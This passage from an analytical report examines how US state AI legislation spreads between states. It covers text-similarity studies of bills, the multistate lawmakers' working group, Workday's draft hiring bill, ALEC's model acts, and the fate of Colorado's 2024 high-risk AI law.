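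The algorithm adds points for words that match in the same order and subtracts points for mismatches and gaps. Linder and colleagues illustrate it with an Alaska bill and a North Carolina bill on a balanced-budget compact. One bill adds "new sections" to a statute, the other adds "a new article," and the article numbers differ. Suppose each matching word adds 2 points and each difference subtracts 1. The phrase "compact for a balanced budget" alone scores 10. The longer passage around it has 13 matching words and three differences, so it scores 23 and the algorithm keeps it instead.

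Bills are full of stock phrases that can make unrelated laws look alike. Linder and colleagues therefore compared each shared passage with 1,000 randomly chosen ones and lowered its score in proportion to its average similarity to them. A passage with a raw score of 100 and an average similarity of 0.7 keeps 30 points, while a more distinctive passage with an average of 0.2 keeps 80.

Large overlaps between states were rare. Of about 225 million pairs of bills, 1.3 million, or roughly 0.6 percent, scored above 100, and 43,000 scored above 1,000. Linder and colleagues checked the scores against lists of bills that the National Conference of State Legislatures had grouped by subject. Pairs with scores well above 100 were very likely to come from the same list, so a high score is good evidence of a shared policy. But most pairs from the same list scored lower than that, so a low score is only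 weak evidence that two bills don't share a policy.

They also found that Republican legislators' bills resembled those of Republicans in other states more than Democrats' bills resembled those of Democrats elsewhere.

Cosine similarity is a simpler measure that counts words and ignores their order. Hansen, Jansa and Gray (2018), in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, used this formula:

similarity = Σ AᵢBᵢ ÷ (√ΣAᵢ² × √ΣBᵢ²)

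Aᵢ is the number of times word i appears in the first text, and Bᵢ is the number in the second. "Developers must publish frameworks" and "Developers must publish reports" have four words each and share three, so the result is 3 ÷ (2 × 2) = 0.75, or 75 on the 100-point scale that Hansen and colleagues used. "The state may sue the developer" and "The developer may sue the state" score 100, because they contain the same words.

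Hansen and colleagues collected nearly 400 bills on 12 policies that spread between 1982 and 2014. They scored each state's law for similarity to every earlier state's law on the same subject and kept the highest score. Indiana's 2000 law letting parents safely give up a newborn scored a fairly high 71.2 against the Texas law of 1999. Indiana copied whole passages but lowered the infant's age limit and added protection for the identity of the person who left the infant.

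Legislatures with short sessions, small staffs and low pay copied more. The model's predicted score for a law from California, the most professional legislature, is about 21 points lower than for one from New Hampshire, the least professional. Spending on staff appeared to be the main reason in one version of the model but not in a second. Copying can also spread errors. Missouri's governor vetoed a bill that cited the wrong federal statute, a mistake legislators had copied from a model bill.

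This evidence suggests that states with few legislative staff would be the most likely to use a ready-made AI safety bill from elsewhere. The first three states with frontier laws, California, New York and Illinois, all have well-funded legislatures, so a shortage of staff probably doesn't explain any similarities among their laws.

### Which states pass AI laws

*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) applies event-history analysis to AI laws. It uses a list from the legislatures' association of 181 AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which states enacted 27. The model includes separate terms for whether a bordering state and whether a politically similar state had already adopted an AI law. Neither made a statistically detectable difference.

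States were less likely to adopt an AI law when unemployment or inflation was higher. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that legislators feared looking indifferent to jobs. States with larger economies and states where Democrats held both the governorship and the legislature were somewhat more likely to adopt one, though the evidence for this was weaker.

The lack of a statistically significant neighbor effect is only weak evidence that neighbors have no influence. The estimate for bordering states was 0.86, with a standard error of 0.94. In a model of this type, that means a neighbor's law multiplies the odds of adoption by about 2.4, with a 95 percent range of roughly 0.4 to 15. With so few enactments, the analysis could easily miss a strong effect.

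The inflation result deserves little weight either, because Parinandi and colleagues used the national rate, which was the same for every state in a given year and so cannot explain why one state acted and another did not. Their list of laws also ends in August 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and many of the laws on it only set up committees or studies.

Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, looked at which states introduce AI bills. Writing for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, they grouped 385 bills and used qualitative comparative analysis, which searches for combinations of conditions that go with an outcome. Two combinations went with many bills: a Democratic-leaning electorate with a young population, and high income with a Democratic governor. Three went with few:

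- a Republican-leaning electorate
- an older population with low income
- an older population with a Republican governor

Denford and colleagues conclude that some states lack the money and staff to act on AI and others lack the desire. Their data are limited for such a broad conclusion. MultiState counted about three times as many AI bills in 2025 as their dataset contains. Denford and colleagues also define low activity as having no AI legislation, although they found at least one bill in every state.

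Party seems to affect how many AI bills legislators introduce more than whether a state enacts an AI law. In Brennen's count for the first half of 2026, Republican-run states were nearly as likely as Democratic-run ones to have enacted one. Party also matters when legislators vote. Parinandi and colleagues found some evidence that Democrats and liberals were more likely to support AI bills that protect consumers, and that partisanship grew faster in votes on AI than in votes on other subjects.

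### How much wording AI bills share

The most direct evidence on copying comes from *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty* (Kim, 2025), a Georgia Tech doctoral dissertation that compared the full text of more than 600 AI bills from all 50 states between 2017 and 2025. Much of the similarity was between bills from the same state, because sponsors reintroduced a bill in a later session or filed duplicates in the same one. Bills in different states also used similar language about AI, but legislators seldom reused text from another state's earlier session, as they usually would if they were copying a tested law.

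*Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, an April 2026 conference paper, covers the same years and also more than 600 bills, so the two are best treated as one body of evidence. According to its summary, copying across states is rare and consists mostly of definitions.

Shared definitions are useful because they settle which products and companies a law covers. If every state defined "high risk" AI the same way, Thierer's complaint about dozens of meanings for the term would be much weaker. But two states can define AI identically and still impose completely different requirements on companies.

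For *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (2025), Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues at Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) collected 1,804 AI bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. Of these, 1,564 were introduced in the states and the District of Columbia, and 240 in Congress. The researchers then searched these bills for text from three model bills, which are templates that outside groups had written for legislators to adapt.

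Their software split each model bill into sentences and ignored any with fewer than ten words. It compared each remaining sentence with the text of every bill and scored the match based on how many characters someone would have to insert or delete to turn one into the other. They called a bill "highly similar" to a model bill if at least ten of the model bill's sentences scored 80 percent or more against it.

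Consider one clause from an imaginary model bill and another from an imaginary state bill:

- Model bill: "A developer shall publish a written risk assessment before it releases a model."
- State bill: "A developer shall publish a written risk assessment after it releases a model."

Both clauses have 13 words, so they are long enough to count. The model clause has 79 characters, including spaces, and the state clause has 78. Turning "before" into "after" takes four deletions and three insertions. The score is therefore 1 − 7 ÷ (79 + 78), or roughly 95 percent, so the sentence easily passes. But the state bill defeats the purpose of the duty, because the public would see the assessment only after the model was in use.

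The opposite error is just as easy to make. If another state wrote, "No company may deploy an AI system until it has made public a study of its dangers," the clause would keep the duty but score well below 80 percent because its wording is so different.

The rule requires ten passing sentences, so a bill that copied nine exactly and rewrote the rest would not count as highly similar.

Pham and colleagues found few matches:

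| Source of the model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Where the matching bills appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law | 4 | 3 | 5 | Congress 5, Illinois 2, Massachusetts 2, New York 2, Washington 1 |
| Workday, a human resources software company | 3 | 5 | 1 | Illinois 3, California 2, New York 1, Oklahoma 1, Rhode Island 1, Washington 1 |
| American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) | 0 | 2 | 2 | Indiana 1, North Carolina 1, Texas 1, Utah 1 |

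That makes 20 matches in state legislatures, equal to about 1.3 percent of the 1,564 state bills. Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and opposition in 2024 may have contributed to the fall in bills resembling Workday's, though their 2025 figures cover less than four months.

The number could easily be too low. Pham and colleagues shortened the 245 bills that ran to more than 5,000 words, keeping only the opening and the passages around AI terms, which on average left 23 percent of the text. They would have missed any matching sentences in the parts they cut. Their threshold also excluded a Connecticut bill, SB 2, that reporters at The Record, a cybersecurity news site, had earlier linked to Workday's template.

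Pham and colleagues searched for three particular templates rather than comparing every state's bills with every other state's, so their counts are weak evidence of how often legislators copy from one another.

### What shared wording can prove

Shared wording may come from a common source, as it does in some of the advice that state education departments give schools about AI. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined documents from 35 states and Puerto Rico. It found that 78 percent cited TeachAI, a nonprofit that publishes model guidance, and that some states reproduced TeachAI's text almost word for word. Anyone comparing two of those states' documents would find long matching passages and might wrongly conclude that one state had copied the other.

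Memon and colleagues found this by tracing the citations. Only 61 of the 5,351 references were to other states, mostly early movers such as Oregon and Washington. Wisconsin labeled some of its material as "borrowed from" Washington. This method rarely works for statutes because legislators don't footnote their bills. School guidance is also not binding, so officials may copy it more freely than a law.

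A common source can produce matching state laws as well as copying between states can, and the Uniform Law Commission exists to provide one. The two routes differ later, when the source changes its text or disappears and each state has to decide whether to follow.

Even when two texts are clearly related, it can be unclear which one borrowed from the other. Pham and colleagues found three bills from 2023 that resembled Workday's template, which The Record made public only in March 2024. They say they can't tell whether Workday had shared the text privately before then or the template's drafters had borrowed from the bills.

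Rules can also spread without shared wording. A legislator in another state might hear about California's incident reports and ask their own drafting office to write a similar rule. The software would probably miss it, judging by Linder and colleagues' test against the subject lists. Rules can spread outside legislatures too. The insurance commissioners' AI bulletin would not appear in any of these collections of bills, because commissioners issue it themselves.

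The finding that states rarely copy AI bills holds for statutory text, but it is much weaker evidence that states don't borrow ideas from one another.

Most AI bills never pass, and Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) complain in *Mapping AI Policy* that the press uses the label "AI legislation" for everything from deepfake bans to rules on rogue AI systems. None of the text-similarity studies separately measures how much text enacted AI laws share with one another.

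Many AI bills would create no duties even if they passed. In *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, Langehennig and Roney (2026) searched about 1.45 million state bills and identified 3,124 on AI. They sorted these by purpose using a language model with human checks, and classed 61.7 percent as regulatory. One in four only called for a task force, a study or a report. Similarly, roughly 30 percent of the bills Pham and colleagues studied focused on task forces.

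Researchers who want to know whether safety rules are spreading should therefore leave out the task forces and count each reintroduced bill only once. Far fewer bills would remain, and frontier safety laws would still be a tiny part of them. An average over hundreds of bills on schools, deepfakes and insurance is a poor guide to how a law aimed at a few companies will spread, especially when a large company and several advocacy groups are promoting it in many states at once.

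### Whether state laws lead to a federal one

Some state policies become national before most states have adopted them. In *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law*, Connor and Clauset (2018) collected 170 policies that began in the states and tried to predict which would become national. Of these, 81 did, through an act of Congress, a court ruling or an executive order.

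The models predicted whether a policy would become national from 40 facts about it, such as its subject and the wealth and ideology of the states that acted first. They were right about 57 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for always guessing that a policy would not become national. California's early support, for instance, did not reliably predict success, because states like it had also started many policies that never went national.

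The number of states that had adopted a policy was no better as a signal. Policies became national after anywhere from 1 to 49 states had adopted them, and the numbers were spread almost evenly across that range, so the average of 24.8 does not mark a tipping point. Nearly as many policies had fewer than 13 or more than 37 adopting states as had a number in between. An even spread implies that about five of the 81 policies became national after three or fewer states had acted, which is where frontier AI laws stand now.

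Connor and Clauset did better at predicting timing. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the dates of the first adoptions, in which adoption starts slowly, speeds up and levels off as it nears 50 states. Using only the first ten states, the model gave 2015 as the most likely year for nationwide same-sex marriage, which was correct. It also gave a median date of 2023 for national legalization of marijuana, which had not happened by the end of that year.

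Three laws are too few for the same curve to give a reliable forecast. Two states had frontier laws at the end of 2025 and three had them at the end of 2026. A curve through those two points reaches 25 states in mid-2033, but if one more state had passed such a law in 2026, it would reach 25 in the spring of 2030. Connor and Clauset never fitted their model to fewer than five states.

Their 81 national policies are also cases in which a state policy took effect nationwide. They did not study how often Congress replaces state laws with weaker rules or none, so their data give no estimate of the chance of preemption.

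State laws could make Congress more or less likely to act. In *Bottom-Up Federalism*, a study of smoking laws, Shipan and Volden (2006) asked whether city laws built momentum for a state law, like a snowball, or relieved the pressure for one, like a valve. According to the Ford School of Public Policy, they found that policies moved up from cities to states where legislatures were professional and health advocates were well organized.

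Congress has a large professional staff, and AI safety has active advocates, so by analogy the snowball effect is the better guess. The FRONTIER Act fits this pattern, since its sponsors wrote it partly to replace state laws on frontier AI. Momentum from the states can therefore lead to a federal law that preempts state laws.

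## Who carries AI bills from state to state

In the best-documented cases where AI bills share wording, a person or organization carried the text from one state to another. A Connecticut senator built a network of lawmakers, a software company sent its draft to legislators, and advocacy groups published templates and looked for sponsors. Testimony, letters and the groups' publications record much of what they did.

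### The Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group

James Maroney, a Democratic state senator, played a large role in writing Connecticut's privacy law, according to Bracy in *US state AI legislation in 2025*. Many other states copied that industry-friendly law, partly because Maroney promoted it through a multistate group of legislators, according to The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*. He then set out to do the same with AI legislation.

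Maroney described his plan to reporters in May 2023, and that September more than 60 lawmakers from over half the states began meeting. By October 2024 the group had more than 200 members from at least 45 states, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*. Maroney said the technology industry had told lawmakers "loud and clear" that it disliked a patchwork of state laws. He wanted states to agree early on concepts and definitions, then adapt the bills to local needs.

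The Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank that gets over 90 percent of its funding from the private sector, convened the group and handled its administration. Maroney chaired the steering committee, which included nine other legislators, three of them Republicans, and an official from California's privacy agency. The committee chose the topics. Meetings alternated between open sessions with outside experts and closed ones for lawmakers and their staff, according to the forum's *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*.

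The best-known bill to spread through the group was Maroney's broad AI bill, which failed to pass in Connecticut in 2024 but became the model for Colorado's law on high-risk systems that year. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the Colorado law, sat on the steering committee.

In December 2024, 62 officials from 32 states signed the group's open letter, published as IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation* (2024). They agreed that AI policy should rest on strong privacy law, that people should know when AI is making an important decision about them, and that humans should be able to oversee such systems. They planned to release draft bills by early January and collect comments in online sessions. They also warned that a model bill written by some members was not necessarily endorsed by the other members or the steering committee.

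The disclaimer was accurate, because the signers went on to sponsor bills with opposing aims. Michelle Maldonado of Virginia carried a bill on high-risk AI in 2025, which Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed as "burdensome." Alex Bores sponsored New York's frontier safety law. Daniel Zolnikov of Montana requested a bill that makes it harder for government to restrict computing, and the legislature took it up six weeks after the letter appeared. Membership in the group is therefore poor evidence that a legislator used its text or shared its aims.

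### Why the Future of Privacy Forum left

Opponents of state AI regulation held the Future of Privacy Forum responsible for the bills. In January 2025, Adam Thierer of R Street challenged the Forum's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, on social media about its part in promoting them. On February 25, Polonetsky announced that the Forum would stop supporting the group. In his statement, which the Forum later posted with its original announcement of the group (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024), he said lawmakers had driven the agenda while his staff acted as "a neutral facilitator." He denied any role in the Texas bill by Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican on the steering committee. Capriglione had worked on that bill with the conservative Texas Public Policy Foundation.

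Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, was not satisfied, and in an April letter he asked Polonetsky for records of the group's meetings and the names of the staff who had worked with it (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025). The letter lists AI measures in Virginia, Texas and Colorado as "developed with FPF's assistance," but gives no source. Polonetsky's denial about Texas is more believable, since he named the organization that did help.

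Cruz's complaint about secrecy was stronger. He said the Future of Privacy Forum had refused to name any members beyond the steering committee. The 62 officials who signed the letter had identified themselves, but well over a hundred members remained unknown to the public. The sessions also ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Legislators may talk more frankly under that rule, but outsiders can't trace a clause to the person who proposed it.

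The group had other critics besides Cruz and his fellow conservatives. Its bills generally required AI developers to give information to the businesses using their systems, which then had to assess the risk of discrimination. Free-market groups thought this would slow innovation. Consumer groups objected that the bills waived these duties wherever there was "sufficient human review," so having one employee approve whatever the software recommended might be enough to qualify, according to R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for ‘hiding’ work*.

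Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy hosts a successor to Maroney's group, the State AI Policy Forum, which first met on September 26, 2025. Miller (2025), in *US states narrowing AI regulatory efforts with chatbots in crosshairs*, called it a continuation of the old group, while Pluribus News' *State lawmakers convene to tackle AI policy challenges* called it a new group offering a fresh start. The forum is by invitation only, whereas the old group was open to any state legislator. Its organizers want "knowledge building rather than outcomes," according to Kshirsagar (2025), in *The State AI Policy Forum*, while some members of the old group planned to publish draft laws. As in the old group, a steering committee of legislators chooses the topics, and sessions run under the Chatham House Rule.

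Legislators also meet through the National Conference of State Legislatures' task force on AI, cybersecurity and privacy, some of whose members also belonged to Maroney's group. Future Caucus' *National Task Force on State AI Policy* describes a separate network of Gen Z and millennial lawmakers from both parties. These groups make it easier for legislators to borrow from each other's bills, but attending the same meetings is much weaker evidence of borrowing than matching bill text.

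### Workday's draft

Workday sells personnel software, including AI tools that help employers screen job applicants, to more than half of the Fortune 500. In March 2024 The Record reported that it had obtained Workday's draft of an AI bill. The draft was marked confidential, but state lawmakers and their aides had apparently shared it widely.

Legislators in Washington, New York, Connecticut, Rhode Island, Illinois and California introduced bills with closely matching language between January 8 and February 15, 2024. Each bill used nearly the same sentence to limit its rules to software that a company had developed, marketed or modified to be "the controlling factor" in an important decision such as hiring.

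That phrase could decide whether the law covers anyone. If an employer's software ranks 500 applicants and a manager interviews the top ten, the employer could say that the manager made the decision, although the software eliminated the other 490. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called the clause "a loophole that swallows the entire law." The bills told companies to assess their own systems, but they required no independent audit and gave workers no right to sue.

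The Record documented how the text reached some of these states:

- **Connecticut:** Maroney said he considered Workday's ideas after its executives sent him the model. Key language in his bill matched it almost word for word.
- **Washington:** Representative Clyde Shavers said he had worked with Workday and other technology companies, and had spoken with a California legislator who was introducing a similar bill.
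- **California:** Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's press release quoted the Workday lobbyist Chandler Morse, who said the company was "pleased to have contributed to its development."

Workday said it had not lobbied on AI governance in Rhode Island or Illinois. If that is true, the text reached those states some other way, perhaps through another legislator. Morse had also testified in Maryland in October 2023, but no Maryland bill had followed by the time of the report. He said he was in active discussions in at least five state capitals.

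A second Workday executive presented the company's ideas to Maroney's working group on March 1, 2024, two weeks after the last of the six bills. The text is more likely to have spread through any earlier contact between Workday and the group's members than through that session.

Workday defended the substance of its draft. A spokesperson called impact assessments a "tried and tested tool" and pointed out that the California bill would put the state attorney general and Civil Rights Department in charge of compliance. The spokesperson also said the law should distinguish decisions controlled by AI from those where an informed person uses its output and remains accountable. That distinction is reasonable in principle, but the employer would decide which side its own software fell on, and Workday's customers have an obvious reason to choose the unregulated side.

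Morse told Maryland lawmakers that states needed to settle on a common model, and Morse's company had already written one. OpenAI also argued for consistency two years later.

### The Online Civil Rights Act

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, a national organization on the other side of the dispute, wrote a model bill called the Online Civil Rights Act. It would prohibit discrimination by algorithms and let people sue over it.

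Pham and colleagues' matches suggest that this model drew more interest in Congress than Workday's did, but Illinois, New York and Washington each had bills resembling both. Legislators in those states could therefore compare a text that served employers with one that served job applicants.

### ALEC's models

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), founded in 1973, is the best-known publisher of model state laws. It has more than 2,000 state legislators as members and promotes limited government and free markets. Companies and foundations help fund it. Morabito (2026) presents seven ALEC model policies on AI in *State AI Policy Toolkit* and says that legislators, industry representatives and policy experts on an ALEC task force developed and vetted them.

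A legislator who belongs to ALEC submits a draft, which ALEC posts online before the task force debates and votes on it. Legislators on ALEC's board then give final approval, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Mental Health Transparency and Accountability Act*. ALEC removes drafts that fail, which makes it harder to see what its members rejected.

Outside groups can write ALEC's model bills. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an advocacy group, says it drafted the AI Tax Non-Discrimination Act that ALEC members adopted in July 2025. The group also says in *Taxing Bias* (2025) that private-sector members voted alongside legislators. ALEC's description of itself as a membership organization of state legislators is accurate but leaves out the private-sector members.

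ALEC's *Model State Artificial Intelligence Act*, from 2024, imposes no safety duties on AI companies in general. It does four main things:

1. It creates an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy under the attorney general, to identify rules that obstruct AI and gaps where existing law fails to prevent concrete harm.
2. It has the office review the state's existing AI rules, and invites agencies to list the AI systems they use.
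3. It sets up a "learning laboratory" in which companies and officials study particular uses of AI.
4. It lets participating companies apply for temporary relief from state rules, such as lower fines or more time to fix violations.

An agreement for regulatory relief lasts up to 12 months and can be extended once for another 12. The act expires after one year unless the legislature renews it, so a company that joined late might lose its protection before its first agreement ended. A state that copied the model without noticing this mismatch would have to fix the dates.

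Utah's 2024 AI law also created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and a learning laboratory that can grant regulatory relief. Pham and colleagues matched a Utah bill to ALEC's text, but ALEC could have copied Utah.

Montana enacted its right-to-compute law before ALEC adopted its model Right to Compute Act, so the law cannot count as a success for ALEC's template. The legislature received Zolnikov's bill on January 24, 2025, and the governor signed it on April 16, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). ALEC adopted its model on August 11. James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* says the model closely follows Montana's structure, and R Street Institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year* calls the two "essentially identical."

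ALEC's model bill would require any government restriction on owning or using computing resources to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. Courts normally apply a test that strict only to laws that burden fundamental rights. If enacted as an ordinary statute, the bill could bind cities and state agencies, but it would not stop a later legislature from passing an AI safety law, because a legislature can amend its own statutes. The constitutional amendment that New Hampshire legislators considered would go much further, because it could limit the legislature too.

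ALEC then promoted the text through its sister organization, ALEC Action, which backed New Hampshire's separate bill, HB 1124, and said that it built on the ALEC model (*Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute*). Ohio legislators introduced their own version in the summer of 2025, around the time ALEC adopted its model, so they may have taken the idea straight from Montana. South Dakota lawmakers were also considering one, according to Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket*.

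ALEC took a law from Montana's small legislature and offered it to every other state legislature. If New Hampshire's legislators found the text through ALEC, they borrowed from both an interest group and Montana.

### Groups behind safety and child-protection bills

In California, outside groups often formally sponsor bills, which means they help write them and campaign for them. Encode, an advocacy group founded by young people, and the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit focused on severe AI risks, were among the sponsors of SB 53, the state's frontier safety law. Encode had also sponsored SB 1047, the broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and supported New York's RAISE Act. Its advocates could therefore bring what they had learned from the veto to legislators in New York.

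Child-protection groups have used template bills more openly. EPIC wrote its People-First Chatbot Bill with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. The bill would treat chatbots as products, so that injured users could bring liability claims, and would bar companies from training on what minors type. More than 70 organizations endorsed it, according to EPIC's *Broad, Diverse Coalition Backs New People-First Model Chatbot Bill* (2026). They included groups representing nurses, farmers, and parents who had lost children, as well as the Alliance for Secure AI, an AI safety group.

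Representative Monique Priestley, who introduced the People-First bill in Vermont, had signed the working group's letter a year earlier. EPIC therefore found its first sponsor among legislators who were already in contact with colleagues in other states. The coalition behind the Kids Code, a model law on children's online privacy and safety, added chatbots to its 2026 template, and supporters expected online safety bills in at least half a dozen states, according to Pluribus News' *Chatbot risks prompt expansion of Kids Code bills*. The Transparency Coalition, a Washington state nonprofit, promotes bills on chatbots and on disclosure of training data.

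Advocates sometimes work with companies. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, joined OpenAI in proposing a California ballot measure to protect chatbot users under 18. The measure would have banned advertising aimed at children and the sale of minors' data. Critics saw it as a way to avoid stricter state requirements, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*.

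A model bill's title can also mislead. The Cicero Institute, a conservative think tank, published a template in 2025 called the *Model State AI Innovation and Child Protection Act*. Its first finding is that existing regulation often creates unnecessary barriers to AI.

### Company lobbying and campaign money

Trade associations mostly work to stop or weaken bills. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, joined a coalition letter against SB 243, California's companion chatbot bill. CCIA (2025) said it preferred media literacy and parental tools. Governor Newsom signed the bill despite the opposition.

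Companies also work with the officials who enforce state law. In November 2025, Utah's Republican attorney general and North Carolina's Democratic one announced an AI task force in partnership with OpenAI and Microsoft. Its aims include developing "basic safeguards" for AI developers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Bipartisan State Attorneys General and Industry Leaders Launch National Task Force* (2025). Attorneys general could come to expect developers to meet safeguards that the two companies helped define and no legislature voted on.

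The largest sums have gone into elections. Leading the Future, a political fund launched in August 2025, raised more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It picked Bores as its first target when he ran for Congress. Meta created its own funds for state races. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

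Campaign money can affect the spread of laws without leaving any shared wording. If a legislator in another state sees what happened to Bores and decides not to introduce a frontier bill, researchers have no text to compare. Studies that compare bill texts are therefore better at finding the groups that promote bills than the groups that prevent them.

### What text comparison shows about interest groups

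LaCombe, Audero and Spicka (2025) did this kind of study on another subject in *Model Legislation and the Diffusion of LGBTQ Policies*. They identified model bills for two policies with opposite supporters and traced the bills' wording across states. One policy was a ban on gender-affirming care (medical treatment for gender transition), and the other was a ban on conversion therapy, which tries to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity.

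They found that states borrowed extensively for both policies, from interest groups and from other states. Interest groups were more central to the spread of the bans on gender-affirming care. States were significantly more likely to borrow from states with similar partisan control, ideology and legislative resources.

Comparing each state's bill with both the model bills and other states' bills is a much better test than comparing it with the models alone, because it can distinguish a group that supplies text to many states directly from one whose text reaches a single state and spreads from there. For AI, researchers could compare each right-to-compute bill with Montana's law and ALEC's model. Those two texts are so similar that the results might be ambiguous unless researchers relied on the few places where they differ.

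LGBTQ policy may be a poor guide to how AI laws will spread, however. National organizations had clear positions on both bans, and the parties had mostly taken sides. On AI, a Montana Republican and a Vermont Democrat could sign the same letter and then carry bills with opposite aims. Bill wording might also come more often from a company such as Workday, which wants a regulation it can accept, than from an ideological group.

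### Outsiders and short-staffed legislatures

Critics object that model bills let unelected people write the law. Workday's draft is a good example, since the company's lawyers could write the sentence that decided whether its customers had any duties. Readers of the six bills had no way to know that this sentence resembled one in a confidential corporate document. ALEC and EPIC at least publish their model bills, so an opponent can compare them with a legislator's bill.

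Defenders reply that many legislators are part-time, have few staff and must vote on subjects they know little about, so they need outside help. A published template that lawyers have worked on may be better than a rushed local draft, and legislators remain responsible for what they pass. Hansen and colleagues found that less professional legislatures copy more, which supports this reply.

A general shortage of staff does not explain Workday's success very well. California, New York and Illinois have well-funded legislatures, yet all three had matching bills, and Maroney was not a novice. A shortage of AI expertise is a better explanation, because in early 2024 few legislative offices anywhere had drafted rules for automated hiring. That would make a company selling those tools an especially risky source of advice.

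Disclosure would be more useful than a ban on model bills, which would do little good because lobbyists could still suggest wording by phone. A legislature could require sponsors to attach any outside draft they relied on, much as Wisconsin's education officials labeled the AI guidance they borrowed from Washington state. This would add almost no work for a short-staffed office.

### Telling influence from convenience

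A matching passage is compatible with two stories. In one, a legislator already wants to regulate AI hiring tools and takes the nearest competent draft to save time. In the other, a company or advocacy group persuades the legislator to adopt a policy that they would otherwise have rejected. The two stories predict different things:

| Evidence | Borrowing for convenience | Outside influence |
|---|---|---|
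| Where copying occurs | Mostly in legislatures with few staff | Mostly where the group lobbies, whatever the staffing |
| Which passages match | Definitions and routine procedure | Clauses that benefit the group |
| What happens after criticism | Sponsors readily change the clause | Sponsors defend it |
| What the sponsor wanted before contact | The same policy | A different policy, or none |

The evidence that Workday influenced the bills is mixed. The "controlling factor" clause benefited the company's customers and appeared in well-staffed states, and both facts suggest influence. But Maroney announced his plans for AI legislation in May 2023, months before Morse's Maryland testimony, so he did not need Workday to interest him in the subject. The company probably had more effect on whom the bills covered than on whether legislators introduced them.

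If Workday did not lobby in Rhode Island and Illinois, researchers could compare those states' bills with the ones in Connecticut and California, where the company had contact with the sponsors. If the clause survived hearings in Connecticut and California but disappeared in the other two states, that would be good evidence that lobbying protected it. If it survived in all four states or disappeared in all four, lobbying probably mattered less than the first draft.

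Six bills are too few for a statistical test, so the sponsors' records would be more useful. Dated drafts and emails would show what a legislator's bill looked like before an outside group sent its text. Lobbying registrations would show where a company was active, but they seldom reveal what wording it asked for. Without such records, the best substitute is to interview the sponsors, though they have an incentive to remember the idea as their own.

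## Why chatbot rules spread and Colorado's AI Act did not

Colorado was the only state to enact the broad AI bill that spread through Maroney's working group. The state passed the bill in 2024, delayed the law in 2025 and replaced it in 2026, before its main duties took effect. States began enacting companion-chatbot laws in 2025, and twelve had one by July 2026. Contact between legislators does not explain the difference, because some legislators sponsored both kinds of bill. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, for example, sponsored the California hiring bill that Workday contributed to and was an author of the state's 2026 chatbot law.

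### What Colorado enacted in 2024

The act covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, an important decision about someone. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) lists eight areas for these decisions: education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services.

Suppose a retailer bought software that ranks job applicants. Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the official summary, sets out duties for both companies:

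1. The software's developer would give the retailer the information it needed to assess the system, and publish a summary of how it managed the risk of discrimination.
2. The retailer would run a risk management program, complete an impact assessment and review the system every year.
3. The retailer would tell applicants that it used the system. It would let rejected applicants correct wrong data and appeal to a human, if that was technically feasible.
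4. A company that discovered discrimination would report it to the attorney general within 90 days.

Both companies had to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and the law presumed that a company had done so if it took the listed steps. Only the attorney general could enforce the act. A much shorter provision required any business whose AI system talks to consumers to tell them that the system is an AI.

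The legislature passed the bill four weeks after its introduction. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat who made his fortune in technology, signed it on May 17, 2024, but warned legislators that a patchwork of state rules could hamper innovation, The Colorado Sun (2024) reported. He hoped industry and legislators would "fine tune" it before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024).

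### The copies that failed

Virginia came closest to enacting a second law like Colorado's. Its legislature narrowly passed HB 2094 in February 2025, according to Baker Botts' *Virginia Governor Vetoes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill* (2025). Sponsors had already dropped duties on "integrators," companies that build someone else's AI into software they sell, and Davis Polk (2025) noted that observers saw the bill as friendlier to business than Colorado's act. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, still vetoed it on March 24, arguing that it would fall hardest on small firms without legal departments. Mondaq (2025) reported an estimate of nearly $30 million in compliance costs for AI developers, a projection made before any company had complied with such a law.

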